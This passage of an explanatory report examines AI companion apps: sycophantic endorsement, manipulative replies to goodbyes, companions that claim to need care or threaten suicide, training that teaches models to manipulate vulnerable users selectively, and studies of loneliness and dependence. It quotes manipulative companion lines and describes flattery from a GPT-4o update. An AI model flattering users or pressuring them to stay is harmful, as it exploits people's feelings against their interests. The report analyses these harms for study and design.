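They flag 278 replies, close to the true total of 300, but more than a third of the flags are wrong, and the team doesn't know which 120 endorsing replies it missed. If the team trains a new model on these labels, the model will learn to avoid some harmless replies and repeat some endorsing ones.

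The errors also make progress look smaller than it is. If the team improves the model until only 150 replies in 1,000 endorse, the raters will catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 119 others, for a total of 209. Endorsement will have halved, but the measured rate will have dropped by only a quarter, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the work wasn't worth the effort.

The 60% figure comes from only 30 instances of endorsement, and the plausible range is 42% to 75%, which means the raters would catch between 126 and 225 of the 300. The standard is also unreliable, because the two trained annotators often disagreed about endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Some of the lay raters' apparent misses may therefore be differences of opinion.

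Asking lay raters more specific questions probably won't solve the problem, since they already had a simplified version of the scoring guide. The AI judges did better, agreeing with the average of the two annotators at 0.63 and 0.65, but they may share blind spots with the model they were judging. It makes sense to have AI judges screen every reply and trained people check a sample, including some replies the judges passed.

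Overall ratings don't help either, since the same raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Raters may overlook endorsement, but it can still affect them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did. Given 2,000 posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by a Reddit community, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

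The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had found them at fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
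|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The study compared people who got approval with people who got disapproval. It counted apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour as repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval.

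People nevertheless preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and, in the live conversation, were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some described the approving model as "objective" or "fair" and thought they had received a second opinion rather than flattery.

In the first experiment, making the reply warm and human-like instead of neutral had no reliable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Calling the reply human or AI made no difference to these outcomes either, although people trusted the supposed human more. Both outcomes did depend on whether the reply approved. This fits with the work on training models to be warm. Such training can change what a model tells people, and that change seems to distort their judgment more than the friendly manner does.

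The size of these effects is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral group. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the instructions for the live conversation. One model had to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people yielding to the second model's criticism. A fair baseline would be hard to write, since the researchers report that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

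The live conversation also dealt with deliberately ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who was at fault, so someone who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The study measured intentions right after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether any relationship got worse.

The paper also found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A companion can easily apply this by asking what the sister said next, or how she usually reacts to bad news. These questions bring her back into the conversation without accusing the job seeker.

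### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If people like agreement and often fail to notice it, a company that trains a model on their approval should expect the model to agree more. One example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

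Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although company researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

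The company named changes to memory and data freshness as factors, along with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A team that tests its changes one at a time could make the same mistake, so it also needs to test the final combination.

The error was serious because, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company adjusted the system prompt on the Sunday night and spent about a day restoring the older model. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

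That last promise matters most for a company that makes AI companions. Its users come for comfort, so their ratings will probably reward endorsement even more than those of ChatGPT users did. The company should decide before a test begins how much endorsement it will accept, because withdrawing a version will be hard to justify once users have said they love it.

### Answering "I feel stupid"

In the late-night message about the job, "I feel stupid for having hoped" combines a feeling of embarrassment with a judgment that hoping was foolish. A companion can fully accept the feeling without agreeing with the judgment.

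Suppose a job seeker feels stupid for having hoped to get a job that turned them down. A companion that replies "It's embarrassing when you get your hopes up like that. You'll know better next time" sounds sympathetic but agrees that hoping was the mistake. "They were never going to hire you. They just needed another name on the list" comforts the job seeker by blaming the employer, whose reasons the companion can't know. A quick "You're not stupid!" avoids both problems but skips over the job seeker's feelings.

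A better reply would be: "I'm sorry. You'd let yourself want this one, so it stings, and that can easily turn into feeling stupid. But hoping wasn't stupid, because you couldn't know the answer until they gave it."

This reply begins with the feeling and explains where it came from. The disagreement comes afterwards and is mild. What the companion says in disagreeing would be true whether the job seeker was the second choice or the fiftieth, so it doesn't have to invent praise or guess at the employer's motives.

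The job seeker might answer, "No, it really was stupid. They wanted ten years' experience and I've got two." The companion should take this new information seriously: "Then it was a long shot. People take long shots at jobs they really want, and it still hurts when they don't get them." The companion has changed its view of the odds, but it still hasn't agreed that the job seeker is stupid.

If the job seeker repeats that they're an idiot without giving a new reason, the companion shouldn't start agreeing. It doesn't have to win the argument at midnight either. It could write, "I don't see it that way, but we don't have to settle it tonight."

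## Starting, continuing and ending contact

Suppose the job seeker replies, "ok. i should sleep." It is past midnight and their CV is due at noon, so they need sleep. But a company that earns money from subscriptions, advertising or paid message limits benefits if they stay up. This conflict is clear when someone says goodbye, because they have just said what they want. It is harder to see in most decisions about tone, where a pleasant reply serves both the person and the company.

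### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to software as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early web chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations. A company can therefore often tell from a user's words alone that they are about to leave.

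The researchers then audited six popular companion apps with simulated users. GPT-4o played the user for four messages and sent a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies from each app.

Replies were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Press reports usually give 43%, which also still appears in the paper's abstract. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Flourish is a well-being app from a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its results show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but they don't show which of these differences explains why.

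The manipulative replies used six tactics, sometimes more than one at once.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
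| Coercive restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the previous topic | 3% |

### Why people stayed, and what it cost

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such lines work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 Americans read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

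| Reply to the goodbye | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

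The paper's headline, that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14×", refers to messages. In time, the most effective line gained about 80 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising "one more thing". Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, as people wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of people were polite about it. One person reassured a chatbot that had said it feared being left alone. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an established bond.

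These experiments probably don't isolate the effect of the lines' emotional content. The neutral farewell closed the conversation, while most of the other lines invited an answer. A harmless question about someone's evening might also have kept people talking. The researchers had also told participants to say goodbye, so many had no pressing reason to leave.

The most worrying result is that the promise of one more thing held people longest without reliably making them want to quit, warn others or see the company sued, although readers did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Pleading and grabbing provoked all three reactions, though the effect on wanting the company sued was weaker. Under market pressure, companies might therefore drop the crudest lines and keep the most effective one. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports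 that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity, so recognising the tactic offers some protection. But in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, an interview with Karpas (2026), De Freitas argues that companies with the incentive will decide what happens unless users notice.

### Holding on between goodbyes

Companions can also hold on to people long before they try to leave. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in a diary, so the evidence includes the companions' words as well as people's memories of them.

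Some companions escalated the relationship. One thanked "my human partner" at the end of an essay and asked the user whether she would be willing to be that partner, which began a romance. Another more or less proposed marriage during an imagined trip to a playground.

Other companions claimed to need care. A student wrote that he was tired of studying and asked how his companion was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and ended up comforting the companion when he had needed some comfort himself.

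Several people described unwanted sexual advances from their companions. One woman told her companion to stop when it sexualised a scene about making dinner. Its apology was appeasement instead of repair, because it then started again. Another woman's companion turned every topic towards sex and, when she objected, told her that sexuality was part of its nature.

In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. Another user had created the companion, basing it on a book character with a mental illness, so the model may have been staying in role. That doesn't excuse the platform, because the woman didn't know the book and the threat frightened her.

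Chen and Hiniker call such designs *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, meaning interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Some predate generative AI, such as a button for declining a discount that reads "No, I like paying full price". An AI companion can go much further because it can start an argument. One woman's companion used to block her when they argued. Winning it back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

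The concept is useful because it identifies the good habits these designs exploit. People who reassure a partner and make up after an argument are easier to keep in a conversation. But the definition doesn't fit everything in the study. A sexual advance that disgusts the user may serve nobody's interest, including the company's, and is better described as a serious fault.

A study of 16 people can show that these behaviours occur on several platforms and how they feel to users, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had posted about their relationships. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and the interview asked directly about conflicts. Some participants welcomed behaviour that others hated, and ten of the 16 relationships were still going on.

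Participants said their companions ended each turn with a question, a milder habit that is easier to overlook. When one man said that talking had made him feel better, his companion asked him to describe the feeling further. A question at that point mostly keeps the conversation from ending. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions leave people room outside the relationship and match the intimacy they show instead of always raising it.

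### Clinging that nobody designed

Chen and Hiniker describe companions as designed to retain users, but they studied conversations, not companies' internal records. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative farewells came from developers' prompts, optimisation or side effects of fine-tuning.

A persona alone might be enough to make an AI companion plead with users to stay. Language models learn from novels and scripts in which lovers beg each other not to leave, so an instruction to play a devoted girlfriend makes "don't go" a likely response to a goodbye.

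Training on engagement can have the same result. Suppose a company trains a scoring model to predict which replies keep people talking, then favours replies with high scores. In the farewell experiment, people sent an average of 0.2 further messages after a neutral goodbye and 3.6 after "one more thing". A scoring model trained on data like these would score the second reply higher, even if nobody at the company had written or read such a line.

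In a 2023 paper, Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research described a system of this general kind, in which a model trained on signals from users' behaviour rejected low-scoring replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any. Its system may have changed by the time of the audit, but the result is a reason not to assume that engagement training always produces clinginess.

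Training a companion on users' approval can teach it to manipulate some of them. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else. One model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. Because a model may manipulate only certain users, an auditor who tests a companion with one calm, contented persona could miss the problem.

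That experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its models were small and its users simulated. Later evidence is consistent with its findings. In 2025 Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated social media audiences, and engagement rose 7.5% while disinformation nearly tripled. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed that rewards based partly on real users' ratings could contribute to flattery in a product. None of this work tested goodbyes, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes misaligned training objectives only as a hypothesis for why companions behave badly.

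Training on user ratings would probably produce different farewells from training on engagement. People dislike being grabbed and pleaded with, so training on ratings should discourage those replies. It would do less to discourage "one more thing", which training on engagement would reward. A developer can reduce the risk of rewarding such replies by cutting each conversation log at the user's first goodbye before using it for training, so that messages written while trying to leave don't count as success.

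### Messages nobody asked for

A companion can also start the conversation. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend's city when her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. Another suspected the platform was responsible for her companion's occasional messages, but she still thought he might be afraid of being ignored.

Some messages that a companion sends first are useful. A job seeker might receive "Your CV is due at noon. You asked me to remind you at nine." They chose the time and purpose of this reminder, and they can read all they need without opening the app. If the companion instead writes "I can't stop thinking about last night. Are you up?", it claims a feeling, and the user has to open the app to find out what the message is about. A good default is to send only what the user has requested, and to stop after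 a couple of unanswered messages without commenting on the silence.

Memory makes these messages more persuasive. One woman in the study said her companion sometimes brought up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel he had genuinely remembered it. Another reopened an app for the research after several years, and her companion told her it had missed her. The trial by Kirk and colleagues couldn't test whether memory draws people back, because its participants returned on a schedule.

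Recalling a memory can help users or lure them back, depending on when the system does it. If the job seeker opens the app the next evening, "How did the call with your sister go?" continues a conversation they started. If the app sends that question as a notification at eleven at night, it is reminding them of a painful subject to bring them back, and anyone near the phone can read the message. Companies should keep personal memories out of notifications unless the user has asked for a reminder about that subject.

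### When a personality changes or disappears

Sometimes the company ends the relationship, or changes the companion so much that users feel it has ended. In February 2023 Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a Harvard study of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT one. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% in the Replika community and 15% in the ChatGPT one also used mental health words such as "depressed" or "suicide". The mental health figures are based on word counts rather than diagnoses, and people who post in such forums are probably more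 attached than most users.

OpenAI announced its change in advance, while Replika gave no warning. The smaller rise among ChatGPT users might suggest that notice helps, but Replika's users also had more intimate relationships to lose. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, the increase in negative posts about Replika lasted almost a month, and users who felt their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse well-being.

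GPT-4o's retirement was unusually drawn out. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it after protests. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. For some users, no later model could be the same companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one person who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

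*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capabilities. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) complicates that reading with an analysis of 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the model's manner or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or answer for its decisions, 42% for access to the model, and only 1% for compensation. Wu used a language model to classify the posts and hasn't finished checking the classifications. The posts also came from just 6,270 accounts, so the results describe the campaign, not GPT-4o's users in general.

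Such distress isn't necessarily a sign of illness. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that it may be an expected response to suddenly losing support, and also a consumer-protection issue. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, finds that the available evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

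Attachment can nevertheless make a flawed model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement may lead users to oppose its retirement. OpenAI had reasons to move people from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which it presented as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. But a company that has sold people a warm companion still owes them a decent transition when it decides the warmth was a mistake.

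### Why some people get stuck

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people talk about such losses by closely reading about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company and the model. When it changed, they believed the real companion was still there, trapped behind a safety filter or damaged by an update. People who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations into a new system, watched the companion fail again, and described being addicted to the cycle.

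People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. One person used a companion while realising that they were transgender, came out to people in their life, and then deliberately said goodbye to the companion. This pattern is plausible but uncertain, because people who choose to leave are probably readier to do so, posts about these endings were less common, and the paper's summary table lists attempts to fix the relationship after them too.

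Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend endings that make clear what has ended. They also want companions to help people move on, to treat roleplay as practice for human relationships, with clear limits, and to direct people towards other people. In their mock-ups, a cloud-shaped companion suggests parting once the user has, for example, contacted a friend despite social anxiety. Nobody has yet tested whether this helps. If a companion proposes a breakup because its user is doing well, the user could easily feel rejected, so it seems safer to make the option to end contact easy to find and leave the choice to the user.

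### Rules for ending and changing

For an ordinary goodbye, a companion needs only a few rules.

- Accept the first goodbye with one short reply that contains no question, new topic or claimed feeling. The job seeker could get "Good night. The text to your sister is saved here."
- If the person needs to know something before leaving, say it outright. "Your application hasn't been submitted, and the deadline is noon" is a good reason to delay someone. "Before you go, there's something I should tell you" hides the reason to make them stay.
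- Treat a goodbye that may refer to suicide as an emergency, by asking directly and giving clear instructions for getting help.
- Apply the same manners to cancelling and deleting. Explain what will happen to the data, offer a copy, and don't let the companion plead.

A team can check whether its model follows these rules by repeating the audit with a few hundred scripted goodbyes before each release. The scripts should vary the personas and include lonely users and long conversations, since a model may behave well only in easier cases.

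Before a company changes a companion's personality, it should tell users what will change, when and why. If possible, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a while so people can finish what they were doing and say goodbye if they want to. There is no good evidence yet on how long the transition should take. A dangerous fault justifies a much faster change, but the company should still explain the change. It should also tell users whenever a different model takes over a conversation, because otherwise they may think their companion has turned cold or that they did something wrong.

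The company should be clear about whether the change is final. Restoring GPT-4o gave people time, but they may also have learned that a removal could be reversed, which would have made the next one harder to accept. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who try to preserve a companion by writing instructions for its behaviour or moving it to another platform. People should be able to export their conversations, but the company should tell them plainly on the export page that another model may behave differently.

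### Friends say "don't go yet" too

Friends and partners often say clingy things when they part, and people like to feel wanted. This is a fair objection to any rule that bans particular words from an AI companion's farewells. It would be odd to forbid "It was good talking to you", and people sometimes enjoy being coaxed into staying another half hour.

But a friend who asks you to stay gives up some of their own evening, and eventually they want to go to bed too. Chen and Hiniker contrast human partners, who meet each other's needs out of mutual interest, with companies that profit when users invest in the relationship. Such a company can also test many versions of "don't go yet" on users without their knowledge. Comparing the apps to good friends also makes the apps look better. De Freitas told Karpas that people return to a good friend repeatedly, but they can also be in a relationship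 with someone very needy who wants them there constantly. If a friend pleaded or grabbed your arm every time you said good night, you would have reason to see less of them.

The objection is strongest for roleplay, where an adult may have asked for a jealous vampire who hates to be left alone. A product can allow that scene if the user chose it and can easily stop it. When the user writes "no, really, I have to go," the app should drop the character and say good night.

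## Testing for benefit and dependence over time

Testing a companion with a few hundred scripted goodbyes can show how it treats people who want to leave, but not whether those people are better off after months of using it. The job seeker might get an excellent reply at midnight, sleep well, and still be ringing their sister less often by the summer.

### What a single conversation can't show

Many experiments measure one session. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), passers-by at community fairs, shopping venues and a museum talked to a Replika character for 15 minutes and then rated its potential as a companion. The researchers advertised a study of "first impressions", which fairly describes what one session measures. Attachment takes longer to form. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon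 University team that studies attachment as a process, because encouragement that looks harmless at first could contribute to a stronger attachment later.

A longer test needs a comparison group, because people often turn to a companion in a bad week, and better weeks usually follow whatever they do. Fortune (2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness declined. That decline is encouraging, but we can credit the chatbot only if similar people without one stayed lonelier.

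Testers also have to repeat their measurements, since early enthusiasm can fade, as it did for the warmer models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Behaviour matters as well as self-report, because people don't always describe their own use accurately. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a classifier counted as companionship. Some of those conversations were probably role-play, but asking only for people's main reason would have missed most of this use.

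Finally, an average can hide the people who do badly. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 people who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for comfort or advice. Benefits were spread broadly across the group, but people with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more reliance on AI, and more AI behaviour that could facilitate harm, than the others, so a test that excluded them would have made the same systems look safer.

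### Relief after a session

Short experiments provide the best evidence for companions. In one study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than activities such as watching YouTube videos. Participants underestimated how much the companion would help. Users in another study, which lasted a week, felt less lonely after each session.

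The comparison with other activities is good evidence that the conversation itself caused the relief. But someone could feel better after every session for a year and still be as lonely before the last session as before the first.

Longer experiments are less favourable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatbot users with a control group and found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends. Only the overall comparison supports a causal conclusion, because the researchers randomly assigned chatbot use but not the desire for social connection.

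In a harder test, a preregistered 2026 study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared daily conversations with a highly supportive chatbot to those with a randomly chosen human peer. The human reduced loneliness more, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A companion could help less than a person and still be better than nothing, so the result matters most for people who have a realistic chance of talking to someone. It also suggests that an app might do more good by introducing its lonely users to each other.

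### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Within each of these, people were assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, which made nine groups. Participants were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

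The trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. A March 2025 version of the paper by Fang and colleagues had linked voice to less loneliness and dependence, and personal topics to slightly more loneliness. Some summaries of the trial still describe such effects, but designers shouldn't choose between voice and text on that basis.

However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain the pattern. But somebody who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

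The random assignment provides a weak test of whether extra time is harmful. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If extra minutes were very harmful, the engaging-voice group should have done worse, but it didn't reliably do so. However, a difference of under two minutes a day is too small to show much about someone who talks for three hours.

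The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode showed most of these signs rarely or never. For a small number in the top tenth, a given sign could appear in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most people's emotional use stayed flat or declined, while a minority's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the rise.

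An audit of a few hundred randomly chosen users could therefore include very few of the people most important to study. OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, and only a company with access to its own logs can repeat the second study.

### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, then at the University of British Columbia, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. People in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia answered questions about their chatbot use and loneliness four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Repeated surveys let researchers examine whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first.

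Whether chatbot use predicted loneliness depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots and the evidence that they then become lonelier come from different measures. Press reports tend to combine these results into a vicious circle, which is possible but not established by them. The single question about isolation may detect changes that a broad scale is too slow to register, or it may be noisier. The paper describes its analyses as exploratory and urges caution.

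The order of events also doesn't prove cause. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the study was observational and relied on self-reports. Someone who moves to a new city could try a companion in March and be lonelier by June because of the move, even if the companion helped a little.

### Disclosure and well-being

Telling another person something private usually brings people closer and is associated with better well-being. In an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the same holds for chatbots.

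More intensive use of Character.AI was associated with higher well-being. But at the same intensity, people who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). This difference was larger among people who disclosed more to their chatbots. Among people with other motives, disclosure was associated with very slightly higher well-being.

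This result rests on a small part of the sample, the 11.8% (about 133 people) who named companionship as their main reason. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions, they found no reliable link with disclosure.

People with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and disclosed more to them. The researchers found no sign that the gap in well-being between isolated and well-connected people was smaller among companionship users, as it should have been if companions made up for missing friends.

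Stanford University (2026) reports that Zhang and Zhao suspect disclosure to a chatbot works differently because the chatbot can't share anything about itself in return. A simpler explanation is that people with more troubles confide more. Of the high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. The people in those conversations would probably report low well-being even if they hadn't confided in a chatbot.

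Everyone answered the survey only once, so it can't separate these explanations, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than the data support. A team that responded by discouraging disclosure could silence someone who has nobody else to tell. It would do better to treat heavy disclosure as a reason to check how the person is doing and who else knows.

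### Signs of overreliance in conversations

Auditors who have transcripts need to distinguish someone who uses a companion a lot from someone who is losing control of that use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and help managing feelings, which isn't a problem in itself. It becomes *overreliance* when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. The paper codes harm separately, so auditors don't have to assume that overreliance leads to harm.

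Researchers reviewed earlier studies and derived 14 behaviours that could indicate overreliance. Three to five people then checked each of 114 conversation histories for these behaviours, leaving out pure storytelling. The histories came from 110 Replika and Character.AI users who had donated them. At least one behaviour appeared in 72 histories (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of them.

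The researchers also tested whether language models could detect the behaviours. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Behaviour | Instances | Histories (of 72) | Best detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
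| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Deferring to it on emotional judgments | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Distress when it breaks its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Catching emotions from it | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Fear that it doesn't care | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
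| Claiming that only it meets one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Seeing no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The most common behaviours are weak evidence of a problem. People share their private lives with any confidant, and feeling less alone may be their whole reason for using a companion. Nguyen and colleagues recommend looking for recurring combinations, such as deference together with distress.

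The detectors failed on withdrawing from other people and being unable to stay away from the app, the two behaviours closest to dependence as clinicians would understand it. These behaviours were also the rarest, and they are hard to detect in transcripts. A log of when someone opens the app would show compulsive returning more reliably, and researchers can use a survey to ask about friends.

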